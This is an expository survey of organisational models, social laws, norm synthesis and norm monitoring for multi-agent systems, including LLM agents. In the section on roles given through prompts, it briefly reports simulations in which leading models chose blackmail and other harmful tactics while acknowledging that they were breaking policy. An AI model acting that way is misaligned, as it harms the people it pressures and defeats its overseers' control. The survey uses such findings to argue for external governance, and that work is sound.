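- Every agent belongs to at least one group.
- Two agents can communicate only if they share a group.
- Every member of a group plays at least one role in it.
- The group's structure defines which roles exist there.

Suppose the city has one group for loading bays and another for parcel swaps. Heron and Castle belong to both, and a third firm belongs only to the first. The third firm's agent cannot follow the talks about swaps, since a group's structure and activity are invisible from outside. But Castle's agent could pass on what it learned there, because it shares the loading-bay group with the third firm's agent.

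Designers can also link roles. A correspondence constraint gives the holder of one role another role automatically, as when a region's delegate becomes its representative in a national assembly. A dependence constraint makes one role a condition for another. For example, only a researcher in a laboratory can become its director.

The model assumes nothing about how agents think, so a member can be as simple as an ant or as clever as a person. Heron could replace its route planner with a language model without any change to the group. But the axioms cover only membership, roles and communication, not what the group is trying to achieve or who can give orders to whom.

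### MOISE+

*A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) covers both what a role is and what it adds to rules. It presents a three-part model called MOISE+ and explains it using the example of a football team.

The structural part defines roles, groups and the links between roles. A role can inherit from a more general one. If the attacker role inherits from the player role, a coach with authority over players also has authority over attackers. Links come in three strengths. Acquaintance lets the holders of one role keep information about the holders of another, communication lets them send those agents messages, and authority lets them control those agents. Authority implies communication, which implies acquaintance. The structural part also sets how many agents may hold each role and which roles one agent may combine.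 Two roles are incompatible unless the designer declares otherwise.

The functional part breaks a shared goal into smaller ones. To score, the team has to bring the ball into midfield, then into the attacking area, and then shoot. Goals can be pursued in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. The designer groups them into missions. An agent that commits to a mission commits to all the goals in it, but pursues each one only once the goals before it are complete. A plan can also include an estimated success rate, such as 85%, which the team updates from experience.

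The deontic part connects the other two by specifying which roles may or must commit to which missions, and when. In the example, the goalkeeper has permission to commit to the mission for the overall goal of scoring, so it can start the attack. Once it does, backs, midfielders and attackers must take part. This gives the goalkeeper considerable power, although it has no authority link to any of them.

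Keeping structure and plans separate lets a team change its plays without redefining its positions. The team needs both, because structure guides it when no plan fits the situation, and plans spare it from working out every attack afresh.

### An auction house in full

Suppose an auction house sells the nine o'clock slot at the city's busiest bay every morning. Bidders submit sealed bids, each with a $20 deposit that is also the highest bid the house accepts. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the terms of MOISE+, the house is a single group with three roles:

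| | Auctioneer | Bidder | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | Exactly 1 | 2 to 50 | Exactly 1 |
| Other roles the holder may take | None | None | None |
| Authority over | Bidders | Nobody | Auctioneer |
| May send messages to | Bidders and auditor | Auctioneer and auditor | Auctioneer and bidders |
| Must pursue | Selling | Nothing | Checking |
| May also pursue | Starting a sale, from 5 to 6 a.m. | Bidding | Nothing |

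A completed sale is the overall goal, and its parts follow in sequence:

1. The auctioneer announces the slot.
2. At least two bidders submit bids and deposits.
3. The auctioneer transfers the slot to the winner and, in parallel, returns the deposits minus the price.
4. The auditor either approves the record or reports a fault.

The selling mission contains the auctioneer's goals in steps 1 and 3, the bidding mission contains step 2, and the checking mission contains step 4. A fourth mission, starting a sale, contains only the overall goal. If Heron bids $9 and Castle bids $7, Heron pays $7 for the slot and gets back the other $13 of its deposit, while Castle gets back its full $20.

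MOISE+ attaches obligations to roles, so a duty to pay the price would fall on every bidder, including the losers. Without the deposits, the designer would need a fourth role, buyer, for the winner alone.

The specification gives bidders no links with one another, so they are not allowed to exchange messages or even keep information about each other. This should make it harder for them to agree on low bids, though they can still talk outside the auction house.

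The three roles exclude each other by default, and a designer who relaxes this has to be careful because compatibility is transitive. If the auction house lets an auditor also bid and a bidder also serve as auctioneer, it also lets an auditor serve as auctioneer and check its own sales.

A bigger gap is that the exclusions apply to agents, not to their principals. Heron could supply one agent as auctioneer and another as bidder without breaking any rule in the table. To prevent this, the auction house would need a rule that no two of these roles may go to agents with the same principal, and a way to find out who owns each agent.

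*Developing organised multiagent systems using the MOISE+ model* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2007) presents middleware, software that sits between the agents and the organisation, to make agents follow such constraints. Companies were slow to adopt such tools, and in 2022 Kampik and colleagues judged that industrial adoption of agent-oriented programming was still at an early stage.

### OperA and the contract for a role

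The auction house treats all bidders alike, but their owners may want different terms. Castle might agree to bid only on weekdays, while Heron might want a guarantee that the auctioneer will delete its losing bids. OperA, the subject of Virginia Dignum's dissertation, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004), handles such differences through contracts.

*An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) had already described a society in three models. The organisational model sets out the society's roles, constraints and rules of interaction. The social model assigns actual agents to the roles, and in OperA a social contract records the terms on which each agent holds its role. The interaction model records what the agents have agreed to do for each other. The auction house would write its organisational model once, sign a social contract with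 each newcomer and add interaction contracts for dealings such as a bidder's complaint to the auditor.

Contracts leave room for an agent's own aims, but they make the organisation harder to oversee, because two holders of the same role may have different duties. The auditor would have to read Heron's contract to know whether keeping its old bids was a fault.

Roles also depend on each other for results. Dignum and Dignum (2005) argue in *Task and Social Coordination in Agent Organizations* that these dependencies need to fit the power relations between roles. The auctioneer depends on bidders for bids and on the auditor for approval. Authority over bidders helps it reject late bids, but authority over the auditor would defeat the purpose of the audit.

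### Entering and leaving a role

Personal assistants that shop on the internet take up roles, such as buyer in an online auction, only temporarily. Dastani, Dignum and Dignum conclude that designers need to define exactly what taking up a role means. In MOISE+, existing agents decide for themselves whether to accept a role, and no command creates an agent to fill one.

Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen (2017), in *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents*, describe what an agent should consider before taking on a role. The agent can ask what abilities and resources it would gain, what it would lose, and who would have power over it, and it can compare the role's objectives with its own goals. A role is compatible with an agent if the agent already has all the role's objectives among its goals and has plans that can achieve them. This differs from compatibility in MOISE+, which is between two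 roles. An agent and a role are consistent if their goals do not conflict.

Castle's agent wants slots at low prices and knows how to bid, so the role of bidder is compatible with it. The role of auctioneer isn't consistent with its goals, because an auctioneer has to sell to the highest bidder even when that bidder is Heron.

The organisation also has to choose which agents to admit. One extension of OperA adds a gatekeeper that admits agents whose capabilities match the role. The gatekeeper relies on what applicants report, so an agent that exaggerates its abilities may get in. The auction house could instead test each applicant with a practice sale.

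Leaving a role can be harder than entering it. Suppose the auctioneer quits after collecting the deposits. The group no longer has its one auctioneer, nobody is committed to the selling mission, and the bidders' money is stuck. The house could require a holder to finish its missions before leaving, but that would not help if the agent crashed. A safer design attaches the records and the deposit account to the role, so that a successor gets access to them and the former holder loses it.

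A successor takes over the role, but the previous holder keeps what it learned. If Heron's agent stops being bay steward, it still has information about which slots Castle wanted and when. To protect that information, the firms would need a duty of confidentiality that outlasts the role, or a steward with no stake in the bays.

### When a role conflicts with an agent's own goals

Suppose Heron's agent is steward and Castle is next in line for a slot. Heron could use that slot to earn $30. Taking it would breach the steward's duties and cost Heron a $25 fine.

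Jensen and colleagues review several ways for an agent to settle such a conflict. An agent can put the role's objectives first, which is called social enactment, or its own goals first, which is called selfish enactment. An architecture called BOID fixes the order in which an agent works through its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. An agent that derives obligations before desires is social, while one that derives desires before beliefs is a wishful thinker. A social steward would give Castle the slot. Another approach puts everything on a common scale, so an attractive enough outcome can outweigh an obligation. Such an agent would take the slot for Heron, because $30 is more than $25, but it would leave Castle a slot worth only $20 to Heron.

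The fixed order makes a steward easier to rely on, because Castle does not need to know what each slot is worth to Heron. But it also makes the steward rigid. If a van arrived with urgently needed blood but no booking, the steward would turn it away unless the rules had an exception. The common scale can handle the emergency, but only if somebody has given blood deliveries the right weight. It also protects Castle only while the fine is larger than what Heron would gain by breaking the rule.

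Neither method helps an agent that cannot recognise the conflict. Jensen and colleagues therefore built AORTA, a component that designers can add to existing agents to let them reason about roles, objectives and obligations. The agent can then take the organisation's expectations into account when deciding whether to comply. AORTA assumes that the agent shares the organisation's vocabulary, but newcomers to an open system may not.

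Preventing the conflict is often simpler than resolving it. If a neutral agent were steward, it would have no van to favour.

### Roles written as prompts

Designers usually give a language-model agent its role in a text prompt, which may be as short as "You are the auctioneer." Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* that a label is too abstract to guide behaviour, because it does not settle how the agent should interpret a situation, resolve trade-offs or stay consistent over time. They propose a structured persona description with a stable core of role, values, responsibilities and boundaries, and a changing part for current priorities and relationships. The system would store commitments and memories outside the model and give it the relevant ones before each decision. Their argument is conceptual, and they accept that a persona also needs norms and institutional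 roles.

Even a detailed prompt only describes the limits of a role and does not enforce them. An agent prompted to act as the auditor can still start a sale if its software includes a tool for it. *Institutional AI* proposes keeping the limits outside the model, in a governance graph that defines who can act, what they can observe, which actions incur costs and how to record the evidence. It cites simulations in which leading models chose blackmail and other harmful tactics while acknowledging that they were violating policy.

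Experiments suggest that a title alone adds little. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field made no significant difference for five of the six. Giving it the persona of a layperson or a small child generally lowered its accuracy.

Roles may matter more when they divide work and authority. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived 14 types of failure from 150 records of agent teams at work, then classified the failures in more than 1,600 records from seven systems. Agents disobeying their role specification accounted for only 1.5% of the failures, compared with 15.7% for needlessly repeating steps. These are shares of failures, so they do not measure how often agents stepped outside their roles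 without causing a failure.

One of the seven systems, ChatDev, imitates a software company. Its chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before covering every requirement. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role prompts so that only the superior could end a conversation, much like adding an authority link in MOISE+. ChatDev's success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25% to 34.4%, or from 8 tasks to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. When they instead changed the workflow so that work continued until the chief technology officer was satisfied with the reviews, the rate reached 40.6%.

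They also took a pair of agents that solved mathematics problems and replaced it with a solver, a coder and a verifier. This raised accuracy from 84.25% to 88.83% with GPT-4o, but only from 84.75% to 85.5% with the older GPT-4. Keeping the pair and giving it a clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy to at least 89% with both models. The instruction to check the work seems to have mattered more than having a separate agent check it.

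Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared hierarchies with flat teams across 180 combinations of model, team structure and task, keeping tools and computing budgets the same. In a hierarchy, a coordinator handed out the work and combined the results, while the members of a flat team talked directly to one another. The changes below are relative to a single agent:

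| Task | Team with a coordinator | Flat team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.9% better | 74.5% better |
| Web browsing | 0.2% better | 9.2% better |

Both teams did better than a single agent on financial analysis because it splits into parts that several agents can do at once. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time, so they may be less useful on the same tasks as models get stronger.

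A coordinator can catch mistakes before they spread. In the same experiments, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked in parallel without communicating, but only 4.4-fold under a coordinator. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put faulty agents into teams. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures they tested.

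In all these team experiments the agents shared a task, so a coordinator had no reason to favour one member over another. Heron's agent would have such a reason if it coordinated Castle's vans. A hierarchy of agents with different owners therefore needs a check on the coordinator, like the auditor's authority over the auctioneer.

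## How norms are written so that software can apply them

The auction house's auditor has to compare what the auctioneer did with what the auctioneer's role requires. If the auditor is a program, somebody has to write those requirements in a form it can apply. The simplest form is a social law, which lists the actions that agents may not take in each situation. More elaborate forms account for the possibility that agents disobey.

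### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, looked for a way to run many robots in one building that falls between central programming and case-by-case negotiation. A single programmer controlling all the robots would have to rewrite the code whenever one joined or left. Separate programmers could let their robots settle each clash as it arose, but the robots might then have to negotiate at every step. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without central programming or negotiation. Each programmer gives up some possible routes but can rely on how the other robots will behave.

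A constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids an agent from taking action a in any state where condition φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. To judge a law, the designer first chooses the focal states, which are the states agents may need to start from or reach. The law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to take it to any other focal state, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law with too few constraints lets agents block each other, and one with too many, such as a ban on all movement, stops them from getting anywhere.

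Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, give an example with only four cells, arranged in a square. One robot starts in the northwest and wants to reach the southeast, and another wants to make the opposite journey. If they enter the same cell, they collide and neither gets any reward. Without a law, neither robot can be sure of avoiding a collision, because it does not know which way round the other will go. A law that allows only clockwise movement removes the danger:

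| Action | Where the law forbids it |
|---|---|
| Move east | Everywhere except the northwest cell |
| Move south | Everywhere except the northeast cell |
| Move west | Everywhere except the southeast cell |
| Move north | Everywhere except the southwest cell |

The first robot moves east and then south, while the second moves west and then north, so they are always in opposite corners. If robots could stand still, the law would have to forbid that too, because a moving robot could run into a stationary one. The law is useful because a robot can reach any cell from any other in at most three moves.

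Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law extends this idea to larger grids by sending every robot round a single loop. On a four-by-four grid, the loop goes up the right-hand column, left along the top row, and then back and forth through the remaining cells before returning to the bottom right corner. The robots never collide, even if they cannot see each other. But a robot that has to reach the cell directly behind it needs 15 moves, or 9,999 on a 100-by-100 grid.

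Their second law is for robots that can see the neighbouring cells. It lays a network of one-way lanes over the grid, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, and adds rules for moving about in the blocks between the lanes. Each robot can plan its own route. If there are few robots relative to the size of an n by n grid, a journey that would take a lone robot t steps takes roughly t + 2n, so a journey of n steps takes about three times as long.

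### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is, in general, NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The problem is hard because an action may be safe only if the law forbids a different one. One-way streets can illustrate the proof. Driving east along a narrow street is safe only if the law forbids driving west along it. Suppose a van's journey has many stages, and at each stage the van can use any of three streets, each in one particular direction. It may need the same street eastwards at one stage and westwards at another. The designer has to choose a direction for every street so that each stage keeps at least one usable street. The choice for one street affects which choices work for the others,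 and 50 streets allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion.

A designer has to solve this problem only once, before the agents start work, and can often see without searching that a law, such as keeping to the right, is useful. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found easier cases. One arises when an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, and only a small, fixed number of laws affects each component.

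When several laws are useful, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, prefer the one with the fewest constraints because it leaves agents the most room to adapt when their goals or abilities change. Fernandez and colleagues compare laws by the utility each guarantees when actions can go wrong. Let E be the utility an agent would expect if it obeyed the law and no other agents were present. A law is α-robust if every agent that plans as though it were alone still gets at least α × E when the others do the same.

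Suppose a strict speed limit has E = 10 and α = 0.9, while a looser one has E = 16 and α = 0.5. The strict limit guarantees each van 9, and the looser one guarantees only 8 even though it lets vans go faster. If better brakes raised the looser limit's α to 0.6, the looser limit would guarantee 9.6 and become the better choice.

In simulations, robots moving fast sometimes ended up in the wrong cell. Requiring slow movement helped robots that passed each other in opposite lanes. When robots had to swap corners under a clockwise rule, slow movement helped on short grids but took too much time on long ones. Without the clockwise rule, slow movement took extra time and made the robots no safer.

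All these results assume that agents obey the laws. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field and calls relaxing it an urgent problem. Tennenholtz (1998) accepted that some laws may be irrational to follow when agents have different designers. This is close to Zlotkin and Rosenschein's objection.

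### Writing norms while the system runs

To write a law in advance, a designer needs a full description of the system, which is not available for an open city. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) presents IRON, a program that writes norms while the agents are running.

In the simulated crossroads used to test IRON, each car sees the three cells to its left, in front and to its right. When two cars collide, IRON compares the situation just before the collision with the collision itself and writes a norm to prevent a repeat. One norm requires a car to stop if it sees cars heading to its right in the left and front cells and nothing in the right cell.

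IRON then gives each norm two scores. Effectiveness measures how often obeying the norm avoids a collision, with a collision counting five times as much as a success. If cars obey a norm 21 times and collide once, the score is 20 / (20 + 5) = 0.8. Necessity measures how often breaking the norm causes a collision, with a collision counting double. If cars break the norm ten times and collide six times, the score is 12 / (12 + 4) = 0.75. IRON combines each new score with earlier ones and drops norms that score badly for some time. If versions of a norm that differ only in what the right-hand cell contains all score well, IRON replaces them with one norm that ignores that cell.

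A norm's necessity can be measured only because some cars disobey the norm. If every car always stopped when told to, there would be no way to tell a necessary norm from a pointless one.

Cars in the main experiment ignored the norms 30% of the time. All 100 simulations still settled on norms that prevented collisions whenever cars obeyed them. In a typical run, the first collision came at step 13, and by step 3,349 IRON had tried 16 norms and reduced them to four. One required cars to give way to the left, and another required them to stop behind a car travelling in the same direction. Breaking the stopping norm rarely caused a collision, but IRON kept it as a precaution. Cars took an average of 27 steps to reach their destinations, compared with 46 under traffic lights and 19 if they never had to stop. IRON found stable norms in every simulation with violation rates of up to 50%, but in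 none with rates above 80%.

For use on real streets, a program that learns from collisions would need to train in a simulator or learn from near misses instead. Somebody also has to define what counts as a conflict. If the definition covers only collisions, the program will not detect that its norms keep Castle's vans waiting longer than Heron's.

Other methods learn from records of past behaviour. In the seminar report by De Vos and colleagues, Mehdi Dastani describes one that revises prohibitions to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour more accurately. In a traffic simulator, the revised norms served the system's goals much better than the originals. But *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that both finding and revising such norms are NP-complete, and suggests looking for norms that classify most of the records correctly instead of all.

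A language model can also draft norms. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model a management goal, the available roles and places, and the events the system can observe. The model must return a norm with a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a means of enforcement and a way to appeal.

### The parts of a norm

A norm that agents can violate must be detailed enough for a program to recognise a violation. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) represents a norm by its type, the condition under which it applies and the action it concerns. A norm about deliveries also needs an addressee, a deadline and a sanction.

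Suppose the city requires carriers to deliver chilled parcels within 90 minutes of collecting them, or refund the customer $20:

| Part | Content in the delivery norm |
|---|---|
| Addressee | Any agent in the role of carrier |
| Condition | The carrier has collected a parcel marked "chilled" |
| Type | Obligation |
| Content | Deliver the parcel to the customer |
| Deadline | 90 minutes after collection |
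| Sanction | Refund the customer $20 |

The condition lets a norm apply to only some holders of a role. In the auction house, every bidder would have had the duty to pay under MOISE+. With a condition, the designer could limit that duty to bidders who have won.

Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, translate norms into IF-THEN rules that a computer can run as events arrive. The delivery norm would need three:

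1. If a carrier collects a chilled parcel, record an obligation to deliver it and set the deadline 90 minutes later.
2. If the carrier delivers the parcel by the deadline, mark the obligation fulfilled.
3. If the deadline passes without a delivery, mark the obligation violated and record a duty to refund $20.

If Castle's van collects a parcel at 10:00 and delivers it at 11:20, the program marks the obligation fulfilled. If the van starts unloading at 11:28, before the deadline, but hands over the parcel at 11:33, after it, the result depends on whether "deliver" refers to the start or the end of the action. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) allows the designer to choose either meaning.

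For a prohibition, the second and third rules are reversed. An agent violates the norm if it does the forbidden action before the deadline, and fulfils the norm if it reaches the deadline without doing it.

Nobody can violate a permission, but a permission can create an exception to a prohibition. A system that allows everything its norms do not forbid, such as the city's streets, needs few permissions, but in one that forbids everything its norms do not permit, such as Heron's customer database, an agent can do nothing until somebody grants it a permission. In Fornara and colleagues' model, a permission for a general action also covers more specific versions of it. Permission to unload in a bay would include unloading with a forklift, so a designer who wants to keep forklifts out needs a separate prohibition.

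### Duties that follow a violation

The refund is a duty that arises only after a carrier has broken another duty. Some duties of this kind compensate for a violation and others repair the damage. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of removing broken glass from the floor.

These duties cause trouble in simple versions of deontic logic, which treat an obligation as something that would be true if everyone behaved ideally. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm identified the problem in 1963. A version for Castle might read:

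- Castle ought to deliver the parcel today.
- It ought to be the case that if Castle delivers today, it tells the customer to stay at home.
- If Castle does not deliver today, it ought not to tell the customer to stay at home.
- Castle does not deliver today.

All four statements make sense together, yet the first two imply that Castle ought to tell the customer to stay at home, and the last two imply that it ought not to. Software can avoid the contradiction by tracking which duties are in force at each moment. When Castle's van breaks down and can no longer deliver, the program marks the duty to deliver as violated, cancels the duty to tell the customer to stay at home, and activates the duty not to tell them.

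### Rules about what counts as what

A program that monitors deliveries receives photographs and satellite positions, and it needs a rule for deciding when these show a "delivery". The philosopher John Searle gave such rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the city, a time-stamped photograph of the parcel at the customer's door could count as a delivery. Researchers call such a rule a constitutive norm because it creates a category that other norms can use.

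Constitutive norms make a system easier to change. If the city later accepts parcels left in lockers, it can add one rule under which a locker receipt also counts as a delivery. The 90-minute norm and all other delivery norms can stay as they are.

But an agent may then try to produce the evidence instead of making the delivery. A dishonest carrier could photograph the parcel at the door and take it away again. The city could reduce this risk by counting the photograph only if the customer does not report the parcel missing within a day.

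### When norms conflict

Norms conflict when an agent cannot comply with all of them. Suppose the city closes the street beside a school to vans from 15:00 to 15:30, while children are leaving. Castle's van arrives at 15:05 with a chilled parcel for a house in that street. If the van collected the parcel at 14:10, it has until 15:40 to deliver it and can wait for the street to open. If it collected the parcel at 13:45, the deadline is 15:15, so Castle has to break one of the two norms.

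This conflict depends on when the van sets out, so nobody could find it by reading the norms alone. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* therefore infers conflicts from an agent's plans. Two norms that look incompatible may cause no trouble if the agent can comply with them at different times. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) instead presents methods for deciding which norms to keep, modify or remove before an agent starts work. The agent then doesn't have to reason about norms while it works, but the paper mostly sets aside conflicts that depend on time.

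The most direct way to settle a conflict is to rank the norms. If safety comes first, Castle's van waits, delivers late and pays the refund. Lawyers have maxims for this, such as preferring a higher authority to a lower one, a later rule to an earlier one, or a specific rule to a general one. These do not always give an answer. The parcel norm covers one kind of parcel and the school norm one kind of street, so neither is more specific.

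Modifying a norm is often fairer than ranking it. The city could stop the 90-minute clock while a closed street prevents delivery, so that Castle would not pay for obeying the school norm. Carriers might then schedule late parcels for closed streets on purpose, so the exception should apply only if the van would otherwise have arrived on time.

### Commitments and declarative protocols

The city imposes the delivery norm on every carrier, but agents also create duties for themselves by making agreements. Munindar Singh and Amit Chopra are among the researchers who model such agreements as commitments. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result:

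C(Castle, Heron, Heron hands over the parcel by 9:30, Castle delivers it by noon)

If Heron hands over the parcel in time, Castle's duty to deliver it becomes unconditional; otherwise, Castle does not have to deliver it. Castle fulfils the commitment by delivering before noon and violates it by failing to. Heron can release Castle, for instance because the customer has cancelled, but Castle cannot release itself. The commitment does not specify a van or a route, so Castle can change its plans without renegotiating.

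In De Vos and colleagues' report, Chopra explains that messages between agents change the system's normative state, meaning who owes what to whom, and that agents and their principals care about this state. Matteo Baldoni and Cristina Baroglio describe software in which agents can inspect and manipulate commitments directly, so an agent can consider whether taking on a commitment will help it reach its goals.

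Agents also need rules for the messages that create commitments. A traditional protocol lists the messages in order, like a script. A declarative protocol specifies which information each message needs and which it adds, and allows any order that fits. BSPL, a language for writing such protocols, takes this approach. A simple protocol for parcel swaps might look like this:

| Message | Sender | Information it needs | Information it adds |
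|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Heron | None | Job number, address |
| Quote | Castle | Job number, address | Price |
| Accept | Heron | Job number, address, price | Decision |
| Decline | Heron | Job number, address | Decision |
| Access | Heron | Job number, address | Door code |

Castle cannot quote until it has the address, and Heron cannot accept until it has the price. But Heron can send the door code at any time after the request, even before Castle quotes. Each piece of information can have only one value per job. Accepting and declining both set the decision, so Heron can do only one of them. Each agent can check these rules from the messages it has sent and received, so the protocol needs no central coordinator.

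### Formal or natural language

Agents built on language models can read norms written in ordinary English, so it is unclear whether anyone still needs to write them in logic.

In De Vos and colleagues' report, Victor Charpenay argues that agents should use formal languages because machines already exchange formal messages and usually far outnumber people in the systems they share. He wants engineers to build interfaces that help people use formal languages rather than make machines talk like people. Chopra associates formal protocols with hard guardrails and natural language with soft ones. Software can block a message that breaks a formal protocol, but a language model may misread an instruction in its prompt or fail to follow it.

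*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) argues for writing norms in natural language. Norms usually start as ordinary text, which somebody has to translate into logic by hand. The result works well in simplified environments but is hard to extend to the variety of real social situations. A language model can apply the original text directly. It may also cope better with a duty to allocate bays fairly, for which a programmer would have to choose an exact formula.

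Anagnou and Salge raise a different problem with the formal approach. Traditional definitions of a norm assume that an agent's designers built in a mechanism for processing norms. Nobody designed such a mechanism for language models, and researchers may not know how these models handle norms.

A norm written in formal notation can still lack an exact meaning. The Open Digital Rights Language is a web standard for stating who may use digital content and how. De Vos and colleagues report that it still lacked a formal account of what its expressions mean, though researchers were working on one. Two programs could therefore read the same policy correctly and disagree about whether somebody had violated it.

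An advantage of writing norms in natural language is that a judge can express doubt. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a language model compares a reported agent's recent actions with norms written in English. It scores 1 for a clear violation, 0 for none and 0.5 if it is uncertain, an option that the IF-THEN rules for chilled parcels lack.

Many researchers want to combine the two approaches. Chopra suggests joining research on norms with reasoning by language models, and Beishui Liao and colleagues propose using a model to read the text and a logical system to draw the conclusions. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, tested a similar division of labour on 6,232 problems about taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration. Models either answered directly or translated the rules and the facts into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and let a computer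 work out the answer. Some received worked examples of such programs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the hardest calculations for three of the eight models:

| Problem and method | o3 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, direct answer | 33.5 | 15.9 | 41.2 |
| Tax, program without examples | 44.4 | 44.0 | 21.9 |
| Tax, program with examples | 15.2 | 33.1 | 21.6 |
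| Baggage fees, direct answer | 37.8 | 28.4 | 6.2 |
| Baggage fees, program without examples | 18.5 | 40.2 | 5.7 |
| Baggage fees, program with examples | 90.8 | 52.3 | 85.8 |

Programs worked very well for baggage fees once the models had examples to follow, but the same examples made o3 much worse on tax. All eight models did better with programs on yes-or-no questions about housing law, while seven of the eight did better by answering directly on yes-or-no claims about tax. The hard sets are small, with only 35 tax calculations, and newer models may do better. Still, the results give little support to a general preference for either language.

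The two methods also fail differently. Programs more often failed to run and gave no answer, while direct answers were more often wrong. An auditor would usually prefer no answer, since it could then ask a person. But many programs ran and still gave wrong answers because the model had translated the rules incorrectly.

### How well language models recognise norms

Language models are good at spotting violations of familiar norms in simple stories. Chowdhury and colleagues gave five models 30 short stories about knocking before entering, littering, queueing, punctuality and giving up a seat to an elderly person. The models had to identify the norm and say whether anybody had broken it, praised someone for following it or scolded someone for breaking it. They answered 95.3% of the questions correctly when the stories were text and 83.6% when they were comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75%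 for text and 92.5% for comic strips.

The hardest stories involved a metanorm, a norm about how to respond to violations. In these stories, one bystander punished others for failing to punish a queue-jumper or litterer. Median accuracy was 75%, compared with 95.8% for stories about ordinary violations. An agent that audits an auditor would face the same kind of problem, since it would have to judge the original conduct and then the response to it.

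Models also make mistakes in the logic of norms. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested did not consistently infer that an agent obliged to do something is also permitted to do it. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can identify the cases a checker needs to examine. In one puzzle, a guard has to unlock a door if it is sunny. The checker needs to look at the sunny day and the guard who left, since only those could reveal a violation. Three of nine models chose correctly. Three others chose the sunny day and the guard unlocking the door, who cannot have broken the rule. This puzzle was chosen to illustrate errors, so it does not show how often models make them.

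Abrams and colleagues tested whether models apply unstated norms. In a typical scene, a cook asks for "the mug" when there is one clean mug and two dirty ones. The expected object is the clean mug, though it would be a dirty one if the person were washing up. Across 9,000 such scenes, GPT-4.1 chose the expected object 57.0% of the time. Adding a formal description of the scene in Prolog raised this to 59.6%, and adding a list of the norms as well raised it to 99.6%. The corresponding averages for all 12 models were 44.2%, 44.1% and 70.5%.

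Some of the low scores reflect real ambiguity. When people answered the original questions, between 31% and 65% chose only the expected object, depending on the norm. Even so, listing the norms improved the scores substantially. GPT-4.1 could apply the norms almost perfectly but often did not work out which ones were relevant.

Newcomers to an open system may also meet local norms that no model could have learned in training. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put models into simulated cafés, shops and other places with 50 invented norms, such as a ban on leaving by a certain door or a requirement to queue in a zigzag. A model had 200 steps to watch the other agents and try things out. A red cross that everyone could see appeared on any agent that broke the norm. The researchers then gave the model new tasks in which the shortest route always broke the norm.

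The best model finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving a red cross, but they learned little from the crosses given to other agents. Training improved this only slightly.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and Baek, 2026) found a related weakness in a simulated debating community where norms governed who could take part. Models failed to learn the norms even when doing so would have made their answers more accurate. When other agents followed the norms but also had harmless habits, models that imitated them copied both, even if copying the habits carried a penalty. A newcomer's agent in the city might likewise learn to flash its van's lights on arrival because Castle's vans do, but miss the custom of leaving one bay free for ambulances. The city would do better to publish that custom as a written norm than to expect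 the agent to learn it by watching.

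## How norms are enforced

If the city publishes its custom of leaving one bay free for ambulances, newcomers will know about it, but some may still take the bay. The city can put up a barrier that opens only for ambulances. This is regimentation, which means building the environment so that agents cannot take a forbidden action. Or it can leave the bay open, watch it with a camera and fine any van that parks there. The fine is a sanction, a penalty that the city imposes after a violation.

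### Barriers and fines

A barrier works on every van, including one whose owner would never pay a fine. It also prevents the harm, while a camera may record a van only after it has delayed an ambulance. But somebody has to decide in advance when the barrier should open, so it may stay closed in an emergency that nobody foresaw. With fines, a van can still use the bay in such an emergency, and its owner can pay or ask the city to cancel the fine.

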